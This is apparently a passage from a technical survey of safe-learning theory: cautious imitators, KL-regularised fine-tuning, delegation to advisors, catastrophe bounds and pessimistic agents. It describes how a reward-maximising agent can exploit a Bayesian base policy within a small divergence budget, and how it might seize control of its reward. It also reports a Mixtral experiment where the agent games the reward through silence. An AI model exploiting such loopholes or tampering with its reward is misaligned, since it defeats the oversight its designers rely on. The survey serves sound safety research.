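The bound on the number of questions grows as the prior weight of the true mentor shrinks. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some such dependence is unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about the mentor and 1,000 important decisions. At almost every decision, exactly one false hypothesis predicts a different action from the rest, and the imitator cannot tell that it is false. It has to ask every time, and each answer eliminates only one hypothesis. A Bayesian that followed the majority would make mistakes far less often than the imitator asks questions. But Christiano's example also includes one decision at which all the false hypotheses predict the same disastrous action, so one of those mistakes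 could be a catastrophe.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions can grow this quickly, and noted that his own bound is worse. But he thought the example unrealistic for early learning, because after an agent has read one paragraph of text, at least half of the wrong hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth should already have failed. As long as this continues, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The hypotheses that survive for long would mainly be those that match the mentor until a moment chosen for a harmful deviation. The important quantity is then their combined weight relative to the truth.

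Kosoy sketched a rule that uses this ratio for a deterministic mentor with two possible actions. Suppose the harmful hypotheses have total prior weight at most ε, and the true hypothesis has prior weight at least δ. The imitator discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ. It then acts alone if the surviving hypotheses all predict the same action, or if those predicting one action outweigh the rest by more than ε. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. While the surviving weight is well above ε, each question roughly halves it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The number of questions is therefore about log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

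Training the imitator beforehand on many of the mentor's actions would raise the weight of the truth, often very quickly. This would help least in a case like Christiano's, where the candidates behave almost identically during training. Cohen and colleagues also give no general method for estimating w, which designers need in order to choose α.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

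An imitator does not try to outperform its mentor, so developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They first train a "base policy" to predict what people do, then train an agent to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this method, then the standard way to train leading language models, keeps an agent safe. The paper concludes that it may not if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator that cannot ask for help.

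The usual penalty is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, here KL(π‖β), where π is the agent's policy and β is the base policy. It is the average of log₂(π(a)/β(a)) over the agent's own actions, in bits. If the agent always takes an action to which β gives a probability of 1/1,024, the penalty is 10 bits. If β gives an action probability zero, taking it makes the penalty infinite, so an agent with a finite limit on the penalty can never take that action.

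Limiting the agent's divergence from β would be a strong safeguard if β were the trusted person's policy, but β is only an imitator's estimate of that policy. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.005. The imitator still predicts the person almost perfectly. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but presses the button about once in 200 steps, so its divergence from the person is infinite. This can happen because accurate prediction limits only the person's divergence from the imitator, while safety depends on the agent's divergence from the person.

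A Bayesian imitator has to leave such possibilities open in unfamiliar situations. Suppose it has never seen the mentor act in snow. For any hypothesis ν about the mentor, there is another, ν′, that agrees with ν until the first snowfall and then predicts that the mentor will take whichever actions maximise the agent's reward. If this exception adds 30 bits to the program, ν′ starts with about a billionth of the weight of ν. The two make identical predictions until it snows, so data from snowless days never changes this ratio.

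Once it snows, the agent can start to maximise reward. These actions raise the imitator's weight on ν′, so each one makes the next more probable under the imitator. The total penalty is at most 30 bits, however long the agent continues, even though the mentor might never have behaved like this in any weather.

Cohen and colleagues prove the general result for an imitator with a universal prior. Whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while diverging from the imitator by at most a constant plus the number of bits needed to describe the event, the agent's goal, and a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must come. The divergence is small if all three have short descriptions. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but the complexity of the simplest event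 that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A designer therefore cannot safely allow much more divergence as the imitator's training data accumulates.

The result matters if near-maximal reward is itself a bad outcome, for example because the agent can secure it only by seizing control of its reward, and if the agent is clever enough to find the policy. It does not show that every agent with such a budget will do harm. A per-step budget is especially misleading under those conditions, because a limit that looks strict, such as 0.05 bits per word, adds up to 50 bits over 1,000 words, 20 more than the 30-bit exception requires.

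Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation, which compares the probabilities of whole sequences of events without taking their ratio. An agent with this constraint deviates from the base policy as far as it is allowed in order to maximise reward. It does this even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one, and it may take an action that the trusted policy rules out.

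### An experiment from 2024

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received more reward for higher scores. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats, about 14 or 29 bits.

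With the 20-nat budget, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence reliably produced reward. The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but by then silence was the expected pattern, and continuing it used little more. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained base model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

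A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that the teacher kept answering with silence in even that share of the training conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple pattern with a small initial divergence, but not the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to test the theorem itself.

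### A base policy that can ask for help

The replacement that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability found in the plausible set. While the mentor's true policy μ is plausible, this lowest probability, ν_α(a), is never above μ(a). A smaller number in the denominator makes the divergence larger, so

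KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

Any policy that stays within a budget relative to the cautious imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the mentor. The agent will never take an action that the mentor would never take.

In the table of candidate policies, an ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns crossing the bridge a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a budget of 7.6 bits is enough for an agent to cross. The cautious imitator assigns it probability zero, so no finite budget is enough. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

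The agent may then have no policy that fits its budget. If the plausible policies disagree completely, the cautious imitator gives every action probability zero. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and preferably to ask the mentor. A designer can assign stopping a utility of zero, so the agent acts whenever its budget permits.

Nobody has tested this proposal, because there is no practical way to compute the plausible set for a large model. One could instead train several models and use their lowest prediction. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important hypotheses.

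The constraint also limits what the agent can achieve, and Cohen and colleagues expect "decently superhuman" performance at best. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant suggested that people can judge the results of behaviour they could not have produced. They could recognise a cure for malaria, for example, even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. The cautious base policy can block such steps along with the dangerous ones, because it has no information about which unfamiliar actions are harmless.

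## How fast can the agent stop asking for help?

The theorem about Mentee shows that deferral fades but gives no rate. We can derive a rate for the cautious imitator. The expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so by Hölder's inequality the expected number of questions in T steps is at most a constant times T^(2/3). For two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, that constant is about 8,000, so the bound exceeds T, and is therefore uninformative, until the imitator has acted for about 500 billion steps. Theorists have made narrower assumptions about the environment and the mentor to get explicit rates for an agent that also earns reward.

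### Delegating to a sane advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, called delegation. When it delegates, an advisor (her word for a mentor) chooses an ordinary action, and the agent sees that choice and the state that follows. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent knows the reward for each state. The agent considers N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves.

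The advisor has to be "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it takes only actions that preserve the attainable long-term value, and with probability above ε it takes a Blackwell-optimal action, one that is best for every sufficiently patient agent. A sane advisor can still perform poorly. In a bandit, where every action is safe, an advisor that picks arms at random is sane. An agent that always delegated to it would lose a fixed share of the reward forever, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

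The algorithm is posterior sampling, with a new draw at the start of each block of T steps, and two additions:

1. Before each action, the agent checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action. If so, it takes the action. If not, it delegates.
2. After each observation, it updates its beliefs and discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

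If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap. As long as the agent has not ruled out the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe even if the agent has never seen the advisor take it.

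In the two-door example, door A is good and the advisor takes it under one hypothesis, while door B is good and the advisor takes it under the other. Whichever door the agent plans to take, one hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor then walks through the good door, which rules out the false hypothesis. The agent could not learn this class without help, but with a sane advisor it needs to delegate only once.

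Delegations become rare because each one is informative. Suppose the agent is following a hypothesis that gives the advisor more than an ε chance of taking the planned action, while another surviving hypothesis gives it no chance. If the advisor takes the action, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis; otherwise, the first loses some weight. Both hypotheses had a weight of at least η, so Kosoy shows that the expected information gain is at least of order ηε. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, so it expects to delegate at most about ln N / (ηε) times.

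Her bound on the regret, averaged over the hypotheses, has four terms:

C · ( ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)·T·ln N / η) + (1 − γ)·T·ln N·(1/ε + |A|) / η² )

Here C is an unspecified constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t measures how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a non-fatal mistake. The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, after which the agent may enter a trap. The second term is the loss from changing plans between blocks, the third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses, and the last is the loss from delegating.

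### Why must the agent know its time scale?

The designer has to choose η and T for a particular discount factor before the agent starts. If η stayed fixed, the risk term ηN would never shrink, however patient the agent was. A smaller η lowers that risk, but it also keeps unlikely hypotheses under consideration for longer, and any of them can force the agent to delegate. The longer the future the agent plans for, the more delegation is worth accepting, because the loss from delegating is spread over more time.

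For a time scale H = 1/(1 − γ), the best balance is to let η fall as H^(−1/4) and T grow as H^(1/4). All four terms then shrink as H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). An agent tuned for a short time scale would discard hypotheses too readily if it ran for much longer.

These rates are good, but their constants are large. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and the generous assumption that C = 1, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only once the time scale reaches about 3.5 trillion steps. With probability at least 80%, the agent would delegate at most about 6 million times over that period. It may well learn much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

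*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier post by Kosoy, extends learnability to countable classes of hypotheses but gives no rate. It also improves on her previous setting, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which only the advisor could see the reward, and the advisor had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes results that Kosoy, then associated with MIRI, left out of the paper for lack of space. Under further assumptions, the agent never lets anything, including the advisor, tamper with its reward or the advice it receives. In another variant, the agent can limit catastrophes that the advisor could not have handled alone. This addresses a weakness Kosoy concedes in the earlier post, that a sane advisor must already be able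 to avoid every catastrophe. She calls this requirement unrealistic for humans.

### An advisor whose choices reveal nothing

Kosoy expected her result to extend well beyond finite Markov decision processes, but not to every environment, and she constructed a counterexample. The agent has three actions, a, b and c ("commit"), and receives no reward until it commits. If it first commits at step τ, then from step τ to step 2τ it receives a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the share of its earlier actions that were a. After that it receives no reward. A second environment is the same, except that the probability equals the share of earlier actions that were b.

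In the first environment, the best policy is to take action a for a long time and then commit. After a longer wait, the rewards are discounted more but last longer. For γ = 0.999, the best time to commit is around step 693, which gives a value of 0.25.

Now suppose the advisor tosses a coin between a and b at every step, and commits when that is best. Each wrong choice lowers the expected reward by about one step's worth. For a patient agent this is negligible, like a short detour, so no single choice is a trap. The advisor also picks the right action half the time, so it is sane in spirit. (For general environments, Kosoy makes this precise by requiring that the advisor take an action with a probability that falls exponentially with the value the action loses.)

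For the first 693 steps, the environments look the same and so do their advisors, so the agent cannot learn by asking whether a or b counts. If it commits at step 693, its values in the two environments add up to at most 0.25, so in one of them it gets at most half of what was available. Kosoy takes the two cases to be indistinguishable until the agent commits. Strictly, the advisor could reveal the difference slightly earlier, because after a long run of a it would commit in one environment and wait in the other. But an agent that learned the truth at step 693 still could not guarantee more than about 0.17 in both environments, because its earlier actions count. More patience does not help, since the best time to commit becomes proportionally later.

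The trap here consists of hundreds of choices, each of which the advisor may reasonably treat as harmless. Such a trap cannot occur in a fixed finite Markov decision process, because finitely many states cannot store a count that keeps growing. Kosoy considered ruling out advisors that accept small losses far in the future, but thought this might be too much to ask of them.

### When risks multiply

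In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues use no hypotheses about the environment. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks the mentor, who then demonstrates an action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that taking action y on input x avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the T payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. Regret is the product that the mentor's actions would have achieved on the same inputs, minus the agent's product.

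The agent never sees a payoff, so everything it learns about danger comes from the mentor. People can observe whether a catastrophe has happened, but rarely how likely it was.

The total regret has to go to zero here. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero, but the chance of survival can go to zero even as the average risk does, as happened to the robot at the ledge.

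In the theorems, the total risk can shrink as the number of steps grows because a different agent is built for each number of steps. An agent built for a million steps has to be more careful from its first step than one built for a thousand, which is again why the designer needs to know the time scale. A single agent's total cannot shrink as it takes more steps, at least if its mentor is perfectly safe, because risk once taken stays in the total.

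### Similar situations

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues represent each input as a point in n-dimensional space and assume "local generalization":

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. Suppose a robot's mentor drives it forward at 20 cm from a ledge but stops it at 10 cm, where driving on would be fatal. Copying the 20 cm action at 10 cm raises the probability of ruin from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 1 per 10 cm.

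Some such assumption is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is unachievable even in otherwise easy settings. The algorithm can run without the value of L, using only the distance between an input and earlier ones. But the guarantee is proportional to L, so a designer who does not know L cannot tell how safe the agent is.

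### Why local generalization is not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. By the theorem, its worst-case regret goes to 1, the largest possible value, as T grows.

For the proof, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other becomes slightly risky towards the middle. Both are safe at the boundaries, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other section.

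With a million random inputs, 1,000 questions, L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the agent can ask in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 inputs. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent's chance of survival is therefore about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

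The proof chooses a number of sections between the number of questions and T. With a million sections, the slopes would be so short that wrong actions would hardly be dangerous, and the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%. With 1,000 or fewer, the agent could ask once in each. The proof holds even if the agent knows L and every input in advance, because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

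### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The positive theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is learnable in the ordinary sense, without any danger. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that some learner who is told the right action after every step makes at most d mistakes, even if an adversary picks the inputs. With eight candidate policies, for example, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most three mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

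Some very simple classes fail this condition. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some threshold the learner doesn't know. An adversary can always pick the next distance from the range where the learner can't yet tell whether the mentor would brake, so the learner can be wrong every time. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues use a weaker measure of complexity, the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of actions). In return, they require "smooth" inputs, which an adversary can't concentrate in a tiny region, so distances rarely fall in the uncertain range once it is narrow.

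The agent runs a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that mispredict the mentor, and picks a policy at random in proportion to its weight. The agent asks the mentor for help at random moments to get feedback, and also whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning that the agent has never seen the mentor take it on a nearby input. Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar actions limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

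Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret for T inputs of dimension n falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million one-dimensional inputs, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For a million ten-dimensional inputs, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent would ask on most steps and still have no useful guarantee.

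### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper also compares agent and mentor on the same inputs, so it does not count the harm from the agent reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. Plaut and colleagues closed that paper by asking whether an agent could earn high reward in a Markov decision process with traps, with one attempt and few questions, and they answered yes in their 2025 paper on safe learning under irreversible dynamics. There, the agent and mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so an agent that ends up in hell while its mentor reaches heaven has nearly the maximum regret.

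The proof chains three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. We illustrate it with eight candidate policies, a million steps, states on a line of length 1, two actions and L = 1.

The chain starts with the majority learner, which makes at most three mistakes if it always receives the right answer. In the first reduction, it receives the answer only at random steps, here about one in 32. Mistakes go uncorrected until one falls on a step when the learner asks, so the upper bound on the expected number of mistakes rises to about 95, roughly 3 × 32.

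The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar states. The agent asks unless the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a state within a distance of 0.001 of the current one. By local generalization, each remaining mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the total added risk is at most 9.5%. Up to a constant, the rule adds at most a few thousand questions to the about 32,000 random ones.

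The third reduction does not change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the environment's responses. In any state, the mentor's action for a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's action for the current one. Each mistake then shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001. The probability that the agent's course of events ever departs from the mentor's is therefore at most about 9.5%. A departure can reduce the reward by at most 1 per step for the rest of the agent's life, so the expected loss is at most about 95,000 out of a possible million. In general, the regret is at most about T times the total added risk, and it is small compared with T only because the total risk goes to zero.

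Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The share of steps on which the agent asks falls below 1% after about 10⁸ steps in one dimension and about 10⁴⁴ steps in ten. It takes this long because the agent has to cover the space of situations with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a stock of earlier demonstrations could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also admit that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs perfect distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one.

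They add that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know T. The agent assumes a lifetime and, if it lives longer, restarts with twice the estimate. This works for average losses but is harder to justify for total risk. In our example, the bound for the first million steps is 9.5%. The bounds for the later, longer periods are smaller, but the bounds for all periods add up to about 60%, and a longer life cannot reduce that total. A designer who wants a low total still has to decide at the start how careful the agent should be.

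Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor is mediocre, while Plaut and colleagues' agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's reward. But their agent can handle infinitely many states and needs no Bayesian calculation. Its mentor may also be imperfectly safe, in which case the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues write that Kosoy's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. That number does not appear in her theorem, which depends on the number of hypotheses instead, though t may be larger in larger environments.

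### Can the agent do without a mentor?

Plaut and colleagues listed learning without a mentor as future work in their ICML 2025 slides. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. On each input, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work on a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so a new input's distance from the typical one limits how much the agent can lose by committing.

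An agent that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. No agent, however cautious, can guarantee a small average regret if every input is about as far away as the agent's life is long, because one commitment could lose as much as a lifetime of rewards and abstaining forever could miss just as much.

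Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains on every input further away than ln T. It divides the remaining, trusted region into small cells and commits in each cell until evidence shows that doing so is harmful. Its regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus at most 1 for each input outside the trusted region. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed source, the average regret goes to zero.

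The longer the agent's lifetime, the larger the losses it may risk without asking for help. For T = 1,000,000, the trusted region has a radius of 13.8, so with L = 1 the agent may act on its own where it loses nearly 13 units, which it can make up over a million steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a large enough T makes up for any error, and they suggest studying inescapable traps as an alternative. An agent caught in such a trap could not make up the loss by running longer. The method also requires that abstaining be safe, which is true for a program that recommends treatments to a doctor but not for one that is flying a plane.

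### Assumptions and rates compared

The rates below leave out constants and logarithms. T is the number of steps, H is 1/(1 − γ), and n is the dimension of the space of situations.

| Result | Environment | Mentor | Questions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues' imitator | Any, without resets | Policy in a known countable class | At most T^(2/3) | Events that are unlikely enough under the mentor stay unlikely |
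| Kosoy | Finite Markov decision process, finitely many hypotheses | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes a best action | H^(1/4) in total | Regret of H^(−1/4) against the best policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Any inputs, or smooth ones; local generalization | Policy in a known learnable class | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Total added risk of T^(−1/(2n+1)) against the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Markov decision process with traps and infinitely many states; local generalization | Policy in a known learnable class | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Total lost reward of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) against the mentor |
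| Liaw and Plaut | Independent inputs, reward changes gradually | None, but abstaining is safe | None | Total lost reward of T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus what the agent misses on distant inputs |

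## Does acting on the worst plausible hypothesis prevent harm?

An agent that asks for help still makes most of its decisions alone. If it maximises expected reward, it will accept a chance of ruin whenever the average looks good enough. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent instead judges each plan by its worst value under any hypothesis that the agent still considers plausible.

### The pessimistic agent

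A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. These hypotheses form the plausible set. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value under any hypothesis in the set, and the agent follows the policy whose pessimistic value is highest:

maximise over π: the minimum of V(π, ν, h) over all ν in the plausible set

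It repeats the whole calculation at the next step.

The robot at the footbridge gave a weight of 0.8 to "sound" and 0.2 to "rotten". With β = 0.7, the plausible set contains only "sound", so the robot crosses. With β = 0.95, the set contains both hypotheses. The pessimistic value is then 0 for crossing and 0.5 for staying, so the robot stays, however patient it is.

The pessimist doesn't tap the planks either. If the bridge is rotten, no plan has a value above 0.5, and tapping gives up one step of reward, so every plan that begins with a tap has a pessimistic value below 0.5. The patient Bayes-optimal robot would have tapped, but the pessimist never does, so it never finds out whether the bridge is sound.

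Since pessimism discourages even harmless experiments, a mentor has to supply the exploration. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws a hypothesis about the environment and a hypothesis about the mentor's policy, both at random from its current beliefs. It then compares three numbers:

- X, the value of the mentor's policy under the two hypotheses it has drawn
- Y, the pessimistic value of its own best plan
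- Z, a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from the range 0 to 2

The agent asks the mentor when X is greater than Y + Z, so it asks more often when the mentor seems to have a larger advantage. It also asks whenever Y is 0, meaning that every available policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is as likely to cross the bridge as to stay. It draws "sound" and "crosses" together with probability 0.4. In that case X is 1 and Y is 0.5, and Z is below their difference with probability 1/4. No other draw favours the mentor, so the robot asks with probability 0.4 × 1/4, or 10%, at each step.

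### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before. An event here is any condition a program can check from the history and the agent's next action, such as "the robot drives off a ledge".

The proof uses a construction similar to the dogmatic prior. Alongside the true environment μ, the hypothesis class contains a copy that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. Let w be the copy's prior weight. The argument then takes four steps:

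1. As long as E has not happened, μ and the copy give every percept the same probability. The copy's weight therefore stays in a fixed proportion to the weight of μ.
2. If the copy's weight is above 1 − β, the copy belongs to the plausible set, because the hypotheses outside the set have a combined weight below 1 − β.
3. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent asks the mentor.
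4. The agent can therefore cause E only if the copy's weight has fallen from w to 1 − β or less. The weight of μ must then have fallen by the same factor, which by Ville's inequality has a probability of at most (1 − β)/w.

This gives the theorem:

the probability that the agent itself is the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/w

Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the copy, so w = 2^(−20), or about one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, 1 − β must be about 10^(−8), which means the agent has to take 99.999999% of its beliefs into account.

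Designers don't need to know what E is, because the same setting of β covers every event whose copy has a weight of at least 2^(−20). The 1% applies to all these events together, because the copies lose weight only when μ does, so every breach comes from the same unlikely failure. A Bayes-optimal agent would usually ignore a threat with a weight of one in a million, but the pessimist takes it as seriously as any other hypothesis in the set.

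Cohen and Hutter also derive the corollary that if a program in the permitted class can determine which actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes any of those actions approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

Training can make a lower β sufficient. If the mentor controls the first part of the agent's life, the weight of μ will usually rise. Suppose that 12 of the 20 bits describe the true environment and the other 8 describe the event. Training can recover at most the first 12, because μ and its copy make the same predictions about everything that happens during training. If it recovers all 12, 1 − β may be as large as 0.01 × 2^(−8), or about 0.00004.

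The same caution might keep an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who types the reward into a computer. Under one hypothesis the reward is whatever number someone enters, and under another it is the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to test which is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses values the takeover no higher than its value under the second, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have proved it.

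### Does the pessimist still earn reward?

An agent that never acted would also respect precedent, so Cohen and Hutter need to show that their agent achieves something. They prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall of its value below the mentor's goes to zero, and so does its probability of asking the mentor. The proof requires that the agent's model classes contain the true environment and the mentor's real policy, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some fixed positive number. A designer can meet the last condition by rescaling the rewards. The agent then considers a reward of 0 possible but never sees one, so only finitely often can it have no plan with a positive pessimistic value.

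The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy kept looking better by at least a fixed amount. The agent would then keep asking the mentor, follow the mentor for k steps infinitely often, and learn to predict the results. All the plausible hypotheses would come to agree on those k steps. If the mentor's advantage lay within them, it would show up in the pessimistic values, and the agent would adopt the better plan. The advantage must therefore lie more than k steps ahead for every k, but discounting makes such distant rewards too small to sustain a fixed advantage. The proof does not establish how fast the agent learns.

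The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin, for an average of 3/4. The agent's policy is deterministic, and its value must be at least 3/4 from every point onwards. Alternating tails and heads isn't enough, because with γ = 0.9 the sequence is worth only 0.737 when it starts with tails and the better reward comes second. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

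This example shows that an agent need not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1, a possibility they had raised. An observer who compares a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads will, with probability 1, become 99% certain that the actions come from the biased coin. If the mentor chose every action, the observer would have only a small probability of becoming that certain.

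The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, so the precedent theorem covers it. The two theorems are compatible because the precedent theorem concerns only who takes the final action. If β is high enough, the agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99%, and the agent then avoids the one choice of heads that would complete the event. Avoiding that choice lowers the agent's reward, so it keeps asking for help until the mentor's own coin comes up heads and completes the event. Cohen and Hutter conclude that an agent probably won't cause a catastrophe if we trust the mentor not to cause one. The example shows that we also have to trust the mentor in situations that the agent has created and the mentor might never have reached alone.

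### The price of respecting precedent

The theorem does not distinguish between harmful and beneficial events. If trying a cure and driving off a ledge are equally simple events, the agent is as unlikely to be the first to do one as the other. Once the mentor has done either and rewards have continued, the agent may repeat it, because a single positive reward afterward rules out the hypothesis that rewards stop.

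Even reaching a new time step can count as an unprecedented event. For any n, the class contains a hypothesis under which all rewards stop at step n whatever the agent does. If this hypothesis is still in the plausible set at step n, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent has to ask. Suppose the hypothesis has 1/(n·(log₂ n)²) times the weight of the true hypothesis, which is typical for a number that takes about log₂ n bits to write down. With 1 − β = 10^(−8), the agent would have to ask at nearly all of its first 300,000 steps.

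Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor, because people very often fail to exploit patterns that their own evidence makes 99% certain. This argument that pessimists can be useful seems reasonable for β = 0.99, but the example with a 20-bit copy requires β = 0.99999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines every possible history up to the effective horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01, two actions and two percepts, that is 4^459 histories, or about 10^276. The algorithm also picks the worst hypothesis again at every step of the plan, instead of keeping one hypothesis throughout, so it is more pessimistic than the definition requires. Cohen and Hutter consider the agent practical only for very simple classes of hypotheses.

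The proof also uses fixed limits on time and memory for the programs in the class. If recognising an event takes more than these limits allow, the class may not contain the copy that punishes it, and the theorem then gives no protection. Raising the limits covers more events but takes more computation. An event that is recognisable within these limits may still take many bits to describe. For a 1,000-bit description and a 1% risk, 1 − β would have to be about 10^(−303).

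### Vetoing actions instead of planning

Bengio and colleagues (2024) use similar mathematics for a more modest purpose. They add a guardrail to the agent without changing how it plans. The guardrail is a program that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. Developers need data that carry information about harm, and every hypothesis has to assign each action a probability of harm, but developers don't have to define harm in a formula.

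The simplest estimate is the average under the current beliefs. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a proposed action:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly harmless | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Slightly risky | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Dangerous | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The products add up to 0.0087, so a guardrail with C = 0.05 would allow the action. If the action is in fact dangerous, it has a 60% chance of causing harm.

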